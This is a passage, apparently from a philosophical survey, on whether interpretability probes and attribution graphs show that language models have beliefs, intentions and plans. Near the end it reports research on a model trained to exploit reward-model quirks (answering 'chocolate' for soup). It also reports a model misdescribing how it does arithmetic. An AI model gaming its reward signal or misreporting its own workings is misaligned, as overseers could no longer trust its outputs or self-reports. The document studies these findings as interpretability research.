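Even a probe that classified every sentence correctly might have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each condition is a matter of degree. They chose the conditions partly for their fit with philosophical theories of belief and partly for their usefulness to people interpreting models.

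Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. For example, it should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and do equally well with hundreds of other familiar facts. A representation that gets half of them wrong doesn't meet this requirement, even if the model answers the corresponding questions well. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its successes, and a representation that is wrong so often can't do that.

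Herrmann and Levinstein considered testing for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model could have reasonable false beliefs if its training text was misleading. They decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. Testing for true beliefs restricts researchers to settled questions, because nobody can label a claim like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as true or false for a test set, although people would like to know a model's view on such claims.

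Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.9, the reading for its negation should be about 0.1. The same method should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and that reading shouldn't be higher than the reading for either half. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, since they describe the same situation. The probes that failed on negated sentences also failed the coherence condition.

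Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train probes without labels. If p is the reading for a sentence and q the reading for its negation, training reduces this penalty:

> (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

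The first part is zero when the two readings add up to 1. The second part discourages the probe from always giving 0.5 to both. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, while two readings of 0.5 get 0.25.

The penalty stays the same if we swap p and q, so it can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. This is the same problem as the earlier one of the agent who is wrong about every capital. A probe for what most Westerners believe could also get a low penalty, because people who believe a sentence usually reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile in practice, and they attribute this to the number of properties besides truth that keep the penalty low.

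A representation is uniform if researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject. For example, a direction meets this condition if it works for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the properties of plants, but not if it works only for numbers, or if it points towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for plants. Uniformity matters because researchers want to use probes where they don't already know the answer, and they can trust a probe there only if the representation stays the same.

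Uniformity is the condition least like an ordinary requirement on belief. People attribute beliefs about cities and plants to one another without supposing that the brain stores both in the same format. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but defend the condition on practical grounds. They say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs, but wouldn't have a single belief-like representation. They also allow for better methods. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complicated sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because a model evaluates A and B separately before evaluating "A and B". If a theory told researchers which layer to examine for each sentence, they could count representations spread across layers as uniform.

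Use requires the model to rely on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces its output. Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to stay dry in the rain, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then steers the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. The representation passes this test if the model now recommends the newspaper, and fails if only the probe's reading changes, as in one of the arithmetic cases above.

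Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version of this test. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, changed the activations along their truth direction and measured the effect on the probabilities of "True" and "False". This is weaker evidence than a change in the umbrella advice would be, because a state that only helped the model choose between those two words would pass this test even if it didn't affect how the model plans a journey or answers an ordinary question.

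Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds is also hard, because the effect a belief should have on the output depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both someone who wants to inform and someone who wants to deceive, but lead them to say different things. So researchers who don't know a model's goal can't always tell whether a change in its output is one that a belief would cause.

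### How far models meet the conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models on all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream (the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to) and on single attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step). In large models, the activations were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did afterwards. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The most encouraging results came from individual heads.

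Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their findings support the view that, on some standard accounts, language models can have propositional attitudes. One of these accounts is minimal functionalism, roughly the view that a state counts as a belief if it does enough of what beliefs do.

The moderate result for coherence matters most for Fodor's argument, which uses representations to explain orderly reasoning. If a model's readings for complex sentences often don't fit the readings for their parts, the state the probes have found may not be what the model reasons with. But people aren't perfectly coherent either, and part of the mismatch may come from the probes rather than the models.

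The result for uniformity needs careful interpretation because a probe can combine directions that are separate in the model. Suppose true and false sentences about cities differ only in the first number of an activation, and those about plants differ only in the second. A probe with the weights (1, 1) could classify both correctly, so researchers who trained it on both subjects would find one direction that worked for everything they tried. Yet the model would have two separate representations, and the probe would fail on chemistry if the model used a third number for that subject. Testing a probe on subjects it wasn't trained on is therefore the more demanding check.

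Some good evidence that models use the states that probes detect comes from their mistakes. A model sometimes retracts a wrong answer but often doesn't, even when it knows enough to see the error. According to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes for whether the model takes its answer to be correct help predict whether it will retract. The probes tend to read "correct" for answers the model lets stand and "incorrect" for answers it retracts, even when the reading is wrong. Steering the model along the direction that the probes read also affected retraction, which suggests that the state helps cause the decision.

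Probe readings that don't match the facts are especially informative. If a model's internal state always agrees with the facts, researchers can't distinguish what the model believes from what is true. When the state and the facts differ, the model's behaviour follows the state, as it should if the state is a false belief.

### True, or widely accepted?

Friedman and Duede worry that a probe might detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being reasonable or being widely believed by experts. In a test set of settled facts, experts accept nearly every true sentence, so a probe that detected expert acceptance would score about as well as one that detected truth.

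Researchers can test whether a state marks truth or some other particular property by finding sentences on which the two disagree. For example, many people wrongly think that goldfish forget everything within seconds. A state that marks truth should mark that claim as false, while one that marks popular opinion should mark it as true. But this test rules out only popular opinion, and a state that marks what biologists accept would still pass. Herrmann and Levinstein think that adding negations to a test set is easy, but that removing every other property that coincides with truth will be much harder.

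Steering alone doesn't remove this worry, because if a model based its answers on what experts accept, changing the state that marks expert acceptance would also change its answers. The retraction results help more, at least against the idea that the state simply marks widely accepted answers, because the readings were sometimes wrong and still correlated with the model's decisions.

It would also be unfair to require a belief state to correlate with truth and nothing else. Most of a person's beliefs about distant capitals correlate almost perfectly with what her teachers and reference books told her, yet we still take them to be beliefs about the capitals. We would test this by looking at how she treats a case in which she thinks the books are wrong. A model can be tested in a similar way, although nobody can run the test for every other property its state might track.

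### Concepts that researchers bring with them

Researchers training a probe have to choose which property to look for, and work on Othello-GPT shows how much this choice can matter. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for whether each square held a black or white disc, and used non-linear probes, which can combine numbers in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes are enough when the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

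Suppose the model uses 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then 1 means a black square on black's turn and a white square on white's turn. A linear probe for "black" that relies on this number will be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. A non-linear probe can combine the number with information about whose turn it is and get the colour right every time. So the non-linear probe's success doesn't show that the model divides the board into black and white.

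Friedman and Duede take this case as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. It also shows that probes can correct this mistake, since the simpler probe worked with one pair of concepts and not with the other. But researchers could correct it only because someone thought to try "mine" and "yours". There are few sensible alternatives to try with an Othello board. With sentences in general, however, a model might sort claims by a property that no human language has a word for, and a probe for truth might fit that property well enough to look successful.

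### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede question the attitude as well as the content, because a state that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might be an acceptance rather than a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who drew this distinction, described acceptance as treating something as settled for the purpose at hand. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she plans the trial, without believing it. Such a state might still meet the conditions, because acceptance guides what people do, applies to any subject and has to be fairly coherent.

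Philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance by what makes each change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. Suppose a user describes a mushroom to a model. The model might treat the mushroom as poisonous if she plans to eat it, but as probably harmless if she only wants to label a photograph. The evidence is the same in both conversations, so a state that changed between them would look more like acceptance than belief.

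Friedman and Duede think that existing probes are too coarse for this distinction. In the mushroom example, the problem seems to lie more with the test sentences than with the probes. A researcher could take probe readings in both conversations and compare them. Friedman and Duede would reply that designing suitable conversations is itself a research task, and that the findings would then come mostly from observing the model in varied situations. This seems right, but it makes probing incomplete rather than useless.

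They also mention that, on some accounts, a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that she believes one thing in one context and something else in another. For example, she might know that a shop has closed down and still set off towards it whenever she needs bread. If models have fragmented beliefs, a reading that changes between conversations doesn't necessarily indicate acceptance. Researchers would have to find out whether it changes with the stakes or with something else, such as wording that triggers recall of the information.

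### What a character in a story believes

Language models also keep track of what other people believe, and a probe could easily pick up one of these beliefs by mistake. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If neither character can see what the other does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains.

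The model answered 95.7% of such questions correctly when neither character could see the other, and 99% when the story stated who could observe whom. Prakash and colleagues found that it reaches its correct answers by relying on the order of the characters, objects and drinks in the story. The activations for "Carla" and "cup" encode that she is the second character and the cup is the second object. The model copies this information to the activation for "coffee" and, when the question comes, places another copy at the end of the text. It then uses attention to find the drink whose copy matches and retrieve the fact that it is the second drink. Finally, it uses attention again to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

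To test this account, they ran the model with the story's two events reversed, so that Carla and her coffee came first. They then moved the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from this run into the same words in the original run. The words stayed the same, but "beer" now carried the information that belonged to the second character and the second object. If the account is right, the model should answer that Carla believes the cup contains beer. It tended to give this answer when the activations they moved were between layers 33 and 38.

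The experiment is good evidence about how the model finds its answer, but less clearly evidence that it represents believing. As long as the characters can't see each other, the same procedure would also answer a factual question, such as what Carla put in the cup. The stories in which one character can observe the other come closer to showing that the model represents believing. In those stories, it forms an additional piece of information linking the observer to the person observed, and uses it to retrieve what that person did. Its answer about the observer's belief then depends on what she could see, which is at least one thing that distinguishes beliefs from facts.

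Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study how models keep a character's belief apart from the facts of the story. If a prompt says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, capable models answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks it is and "red" when asked what colour it really is. They attribute this to two separable mechanisms. One holds a value, such as a colour, in the same format whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. The other, which they call a router, selects the value needed to answer the question.

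Steele and colleagues tested this by taking the part of the activation that carried a value for a belief and moving it into the computation of an answer about reality, or the reverse. They report that in three models this moved the answer between 87% and 95% of the way to the transplanted value, compared with 3% for a baseline. Moving the router between the two kinds of question had little effect, at most 16%. So a probe for the value could detect "blue" but not whether the model is treating blue as Anna's opinion or as the colour of the cup. This is an example of the gap Chalmers describes between knowing a content and knowing the attitude towards it.

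Even the answer "red" isn't a belief of the model's about the world, because the cup exists only in the story. A model can represent what Anna believes, what is true in the story, and what is true in the world. Encyclopaedia facts cover only the last of these, so a probe trained on them gives readings that are hard to interpret for a sentence in a story. The representations of characters' beliefs may also be less stable than the high scores suggest. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, find that such representations are structured but brittle when the prompt changes.

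### What probes add to a belief explanation

A representationalist, who thinks a belief explanation is true only if the model has certain internal states, can treat Mendozza and Søgaard's results as partial support for such explanations, though a doubt about coherence remains. An interpretationist can accept all these results without agreeing that the truth of a belief explanation depends on them.

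Herrmann and Levinstein leave that dispute open. They accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation of truth, but they think that if models had no representation meeting the conditions they propose, attributing beliefs to models would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful. An interpretationist should reject this, because an attribution that yields good predictions is helpful whatever the probes find.

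Probing supports some explanations that appeal to a model's beliefs, but it also shows that some outputs have to be explained by the model's internals. When a model lets a wrong answer stand, a user might say that it still believes the answer, and the research on retraction supports that explanation. In the altered story about Carla, however, the model answers "beer" because a researcher has moved the information about order, and it would be pointless to explain this by a belief about Carla. Ordinary errors with the same cause, if there are any, would also need to be explained in terms of internals.

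The strongest case for looking inside a language model concerns evidence. We can find out how confident a person is by paying her for accuracy. Under the Brier scoring rule, someone who announces the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. She can expect the most money if she announces her true confidence. If she is 80% confident, she can expect 84 cents from announcing 0.8, but only 80 cents from claiming certainty and 75 cents from announcing 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They recommend looking at models' internals, because researchers have poorer behavioural evidence about models than about people but far better access to what is inside them.

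Part of this argument, Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 claim that models do no long-term planning, is harder to make about software agents that now work through long tasks. People can also easily overestimate what internal access provides. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of a model built for forecasting. The probes were substantially better calibrated than the model's own forecasts, meaning that events rated 70% likely came closer to happening 70% of the time. The result was the same for two other models.

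A probe can give a better estimate than the model states even if the model doesn't privately hold that estimate, because a probe trained on how past events turned out can correct the model's errors as well as read its opinions. Someone who notices that a friend's "90% sure" comes true only 70% of the time can adjust for it, but that doesn't show that the friend secretly believed 70%. To show that the better estimate belongs to the model, researchers would have to find the model using it, for instance in the plans it recommends to someone who has to act on the forecast.

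## What feature attribution shows about how outputs are produced

Probing starts from a model's activations and leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. Feature attribution starts from an output, such as "Canberra", and works backwards to the words in the prompt, or the features inside the model, that contributed to it. Measuring how much each one contributed is hard, even for a function with only two inputs.

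### Dividing credit between two inputs

Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the actual input x with a baseline x′. The baseline stands for an absence of information, such as a black image or a row of blank tokens. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input along the way. The credit for input i is:

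> IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output, such as the model's score for "Canberra". The derivative is the rate at which F changes with input i, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The formula therefore multiplies the change in an input by the output's average sensitivity to that input.

Suppose F = x₁ × x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (2, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the two inputs are 2α and 3α, where α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ gets a credit of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets a credit of 3 × 1 = 3. The credits add up to 6, which equals the output's increase from its baseline value, a property called completeness.

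We could also delete one input at a time and measure how much the output falls. If we set x₁ to 0, the output falls from 6 to 0, so x₁ gets a credit of 6. x₂ gets 6 for the same reason, so the credits add up to 12, twice the output.

Both methods are correct, but deletion measures how the output would change without an input, while integrated gradients divides the output among the inputs. If the inputs were added together, so that F = x₁ + x₂, both methods would give credits of 2 and 3. Their credits differ when the effect of one input depends on the other, as it often does in language. In "What is the capital of Australia?", neither "capital" nor "Australia" would lead to "Canberra" without the other, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

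The credits also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), integrated gradients credits 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, although the function and the actual input haven't changed. For a question about Australia, the baseline might be a blank token or the name of another country. If it is "New Zealand", the credits help explain why the model answered "Canberra" rather than "Wellington", which is a different question from why it gave a capital city at all.

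### What the impossibility results prove

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. One is whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. A method is linear if its credits for the sum of two models are the sums of its credits for each. The result holds for sufficiently rich classes of models, which include ordinary neural networks.

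The credit that integrated gradients gives an input doesn't show whether raising that input will raise or lower the output. For example, let F = x and G = 3x − 2x². Both are 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, so integrated gradients gives x a credit of 1 in both cases. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, F rises to 1.1 and G falls to 0.88.

The theorem is about what anyone can infer from the credits alone in the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues add that running a model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer a definite question about its behaviour better than many attribution methods can. We just did this with F and G. The advantage of this approach slightly supports the view that studying behaviour is enough.

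In 2023, Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved a different result, that no method for explaining how to get a better decision can always point to an available improvement and also vary smoothly with the input. Suppose a model rejects all values between 1 and 3, and an applicant can change her value by at most 1. If her value is just under 2, a helpful explanation has to point down, and if it is just over 2, it has to point up. An explanation that changes smoothly between the two must be zero at exactly 2, so it gives her no direction there, although a change in either direction would help her.

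When the question is what a model believes, a simpler limitation of attribution to inputs is that it can identify what the model relied on without explaining why. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. An attribution method could highlight the label as responsible, but Kästner and Crook point out that this doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. To find out, researchers had to look at what happens between the input and the output.

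### From neurons to features

Researchers who trace an output through a model first have to decide what to count as the model's parts. Neurons, the units that each compute one number, are an awkward choice because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

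A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It takes an activation h and describes it as a combination of features, choosing from a very long list but using only a few at a time. Then it rebuilds the activation from those features. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation and fᵢ the strength of feature i, which is never negative, training typically reduces this total:

> ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

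The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and three features are available, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5, so training favours the third. This doesn't show whether the model itself treats (3, 4) as one thing or two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are sparse and combine by addition. The method therefore relies on human assumptions about what a concept looks like, even though nobody tells it which concepts to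 find.

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in the model, but tracing an output also requires knowing how features at one place produce features at another. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for this purpose. Each layer of a language model has, besides attention, a block of neurons called the MLP, which processes each token's list of numbers separately. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using sparse features. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the MLP and follow the computation from feature to feature.

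### Building and checking a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with a transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret than the original but less accurate. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate this figure.

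To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every other, at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way.

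The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected replacement. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The number on the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a Texas feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the number on that edge is 1. If a feature for capitals adds 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.3, the "Austin" feature receives a total of 2.2. It becomes active if this total is above its threshold.

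Credit is easy to divide here because the contributions are added together, unlike in the product example. Some parts of a model multiply values instead. Attention, for example, multiplies a pattern by the information the pattern lets through. If x₁ is the pattern and x₂ the information, fixing x₁ at 2 turns x₁ × x₂ into 2x₂. If x₂ is 3, it gets the entire credit of 6. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but whatever made the model attend to the first token gets no credit.

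Ameisen and colleagues asked their model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it wrote "DAG". The attribution graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence in it. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the nodes that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups, before steering the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Some of the predicted effects on other features are bound to appear because of how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the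 model's output.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A good explanation is that it believes that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and combines the two beliefs. But it might instead have a single memorised belief that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, perhaps because its training text included a similar sentence.

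Asking about dozens of obscure towns would show whether the model can combine such beliefs in general, but not whether it combined them this time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked that second kind of question about Inspector Clouseau and the butler. The graph is directly relevant to that question. Besides exchanging Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave continuations that weren't capitals. These results fit a model that works out the state and the kind of answer separately before combining them.

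However, the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin seems to make both belief explanations partly true of the same output. Alice had two sufficient reasons for going to her office, and people assume she may have acted on only one of them. For the model, it may be more accurate to say that both routes contributed, one perhaps more than the other.

The two beliefs already explain why the model answered "Austin" and not "Houston", and the graph adds how the model produced that answer. The graph also gives us a reason to prefer the explanation with two beliefs to the one with a single memorised belief, so it supports a belief explanation rather than replacing it.

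The graph gives Fodor's theory only limited support. It has nodes for Dallas and Texas, but the connection between them, rather than a node, plays the role of the belief that Dallas is in Texas. If that belief is a step in the model's reasoning, Fodor's theory requires a symbol for it, and the graph contains none. He could reply that the method may have missed one, and nobody can rule this out from one graph.

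### Adding 36 and 59

When asked for the sum of 36 and 59, the model answers 95. Saying that it knows how to add and is trying to give the right answer explains this better than saying that it believes that 36 + 59 = 95, because the second approach would need a separate belief for every sum.

The graph shows two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5, much as a person recalls an entry in the addition table. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

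When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the description was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. The model may have a false belief about its own method, or it may only be repeating what people usually say. We can't tell which from the graph, because the researchers traced how the model produced the number, but not how it produced the explanation.

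Any correct method gives 95, so the two paths explain only how the model got this answer. They matter more for wrong answers, which depend on the method. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a model whose estimate is too high could get 105. Saying that either "knows how to add" doesn't predict these mistakes. The graph suggests which mistakes to look for, and anyone could check for them by giving the model a lot of sums.

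The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also turned up in texts other than arithmetic exercises. In a list of references, the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it predicted 1995. The graph indicates that it added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, although we would naturally say that it remembered when the article came out. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The graph therefore changes how we should explain the output, which we should attribute to a belief about the journal, or something like one, rather than a belief about the article. The two explanations also lead us to expect different outputs for an invented article in volume 37. If the model adds, it should give 1996, but if it relies on memory of the article, it has nothing to remember.

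### Choosing the rhyme first

The researchers gave the model a first line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The best explanation in terms of beliefs is that the model was trying to write a line that rhymes and makes sense, and believed that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and suits a poem about carrots. This explains the last word but leaves open whether the model improvised until it needed a rhyme or had chosen "rabbit" in advance.

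Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that ended in "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit".

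The model's earlier plan to end the line with "rabbit" explains why the line contains the word "like", which no belief about which words rhyme can explain. The graph therefore helps explain the output itself as well as how it was produced. But it does this by revealing a plan, and plans belong to everyday psychology as much as beliefs do. Someone could also have guessed at the plan from the model's behaviour, since a writer who never looked ahead would often reach the end of a line with no suitable rhyme. That guess would have been hard to confirm for any particular poem and risky as a general claim, because the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the transcoder missed the plan or there wasn't one.

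### Whether a planned word is an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether states like these are intentions. He considers planned rhyme words and function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2023. If a prompt gives a few pairs of opposites and then the word "up", a model will usually answer "down". Todd and colleagues averaged the output of each attention head that mattered most for this task, then added the averages together to get a function vector. Inserting that vector while the model processed a different prompt could make it give opposites there too. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Tim Bayne say that function vectors seem to have a world-to-mind direction of fit. This means that they serve to make the world match them, as intentions do, whereas a belief should change to match the world. A function vector for opposites appears to make the model's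 output match the task.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and in each language replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language. However, they had to make the inserted features six times as strong as they were in the original prompt, so the result is better evidence of what such features can do than of what they normally do.

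According to Friedman and Duede, Williams tests both kinds of state against five properties of intentions:

- They have the function of making the world fit their content.
- They can concern something that is still some way off.
- Their content can be abstract, so that there are many ways to fulfil it.
- They involve commitment: they are fairly stable, fit with other intentions and put an end to deliberation.
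- They have a place in a larger system of plans.

Williams thinks that both kinds of state plausibly have the first three properties. The evidence covers outputs only about ten tokens later, but that is enough to distinguish planning a word from being about to write it. Commitment is harder to establish, because while the model writes a line that will end in one word, a rhyming alternative continues to influence what it writes. In his abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams describes the result as mixed, since the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

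Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out Plan A. For example, someone driving to a restaurant that may be full might choose a route that passes another one, while still intending to eat at the first.

The reply is right that an active alternative doesn't rule out commitment, but a fallback is different from an undecided choice. The driver has a fallback because she will go to the second restaurant only if the first is full. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to "habit", which is what we would expect if "habit" was a fallback, but also if the two words had been competing all along and one was removed. To tell these apart, we would have to test whether the model sticks to "rabbit" when "habit" becomes slightly more attractive halfway through the line. Friedman and Duede would say that this means watching the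 model in more varied situations. The test does seem behavioural, although nobody would have thought to run it on these two words without the graph.

### Habits and familiar names

The most obvious belief to attribute to a model can also be a poor explanation of its output. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit quirks in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the quirks contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, pushed more strongly towards "chocolate", which suggests that training had also produced something like a habit. Suppressing the features for the quirks was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables",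 so neither the habit nor a belief that chocolate would get a high score explains the answer by itself.

Invented answers are another example. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to treat every question as one it can't answer until something overrides this default. Features for well-known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress the features for being unable to answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which the model had to name a paper by a certain author and made one up. They found some evidence that the familiar name had switched off the default, although the model knew none of the author's papers. We can say that the model believed the author had written the paper, but that only restates its answer. The graph explains why it gave any answer at all, and lets us give a better psychological explanation, which is that the model mistook recognising the name for knowing the work.

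### The argument that understanding requires mechanisms

Kästner and Crook argue for a stronger conclusion than these cases support, but they are concerned with understanding a whole system rather than explaining one output. To make sure that an AI system is safe, they argue, people have to anticipate what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried, and there are far too many possible inputs to test. Methods that explain one output at a time don't help enough, because even many such explanations don't add up to knowing how the system works. People need to know its functional organisation, meaning which parts it has, what each part does and how they work together. Kästner and Crook think researchers should look for this as biologists do, by taking the system apart, locating functions and intervening on them.

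They use CLIP as an example, and say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect its mistake about the labelled apple. Researchers who studied the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it. The same weakness would be dangerous in a system that scanned luggage for weapons.

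Anticipating a system's behaviour may not require knowing its functional organisation. People anticipate what their friends will do in new situations by attributing beliefs and desires to them. A belief explanation covers more than one output, so it isn't one of the piecemeal methods that Kästner and Crook criticise. Someone who had seen CLIP's mistake could say that CLIP believes an object is whatever its label says, and could then predict many more mistakes. But she would have to see the mistake first, and it is an odd one for a system that recognises apples perfectly well. Kästner and Crook have a strong case that looking at mechanisms can reveal such weaknesses before they cause harm, and that no practicable amount of testing can replace it. Their case is weaker if they mean that nobody can understand a system in any other way.

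Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that understanding a model's behaviour requires knowing its internal mechanisms. They compare a model known only from the outside to an oracle, which we might trust because it has been right before, though it never gives us a reason connected with the subject. In their view, when a network has learned general patterns, the steps by which it computes its outputs explain those outputs, and researchers try to extract that explanation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

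The school method of addition and the model's two paths both give 95 for 36 + 59. An explanation that attributed the school method to the model would be behaviourally faithful for every sum the model gets right, but its steps would be wrong. So if understanding a model means having an explanatorily faithful account of it, belief attribution doesn't provide understanding. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A user who has seen the model get thousands of sums right and wants to know whether to trust its answers gains little from knowing about the two paths.

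They also restrict mechanistic interpretability to models, not the systems built around them. A chatbot may search the web, run programs or query other models before it answers. If it says "Canberra" because it found that answer in a search result, much of the explanation lies outside the network. People can, however, attribute beliefs to the whole system.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

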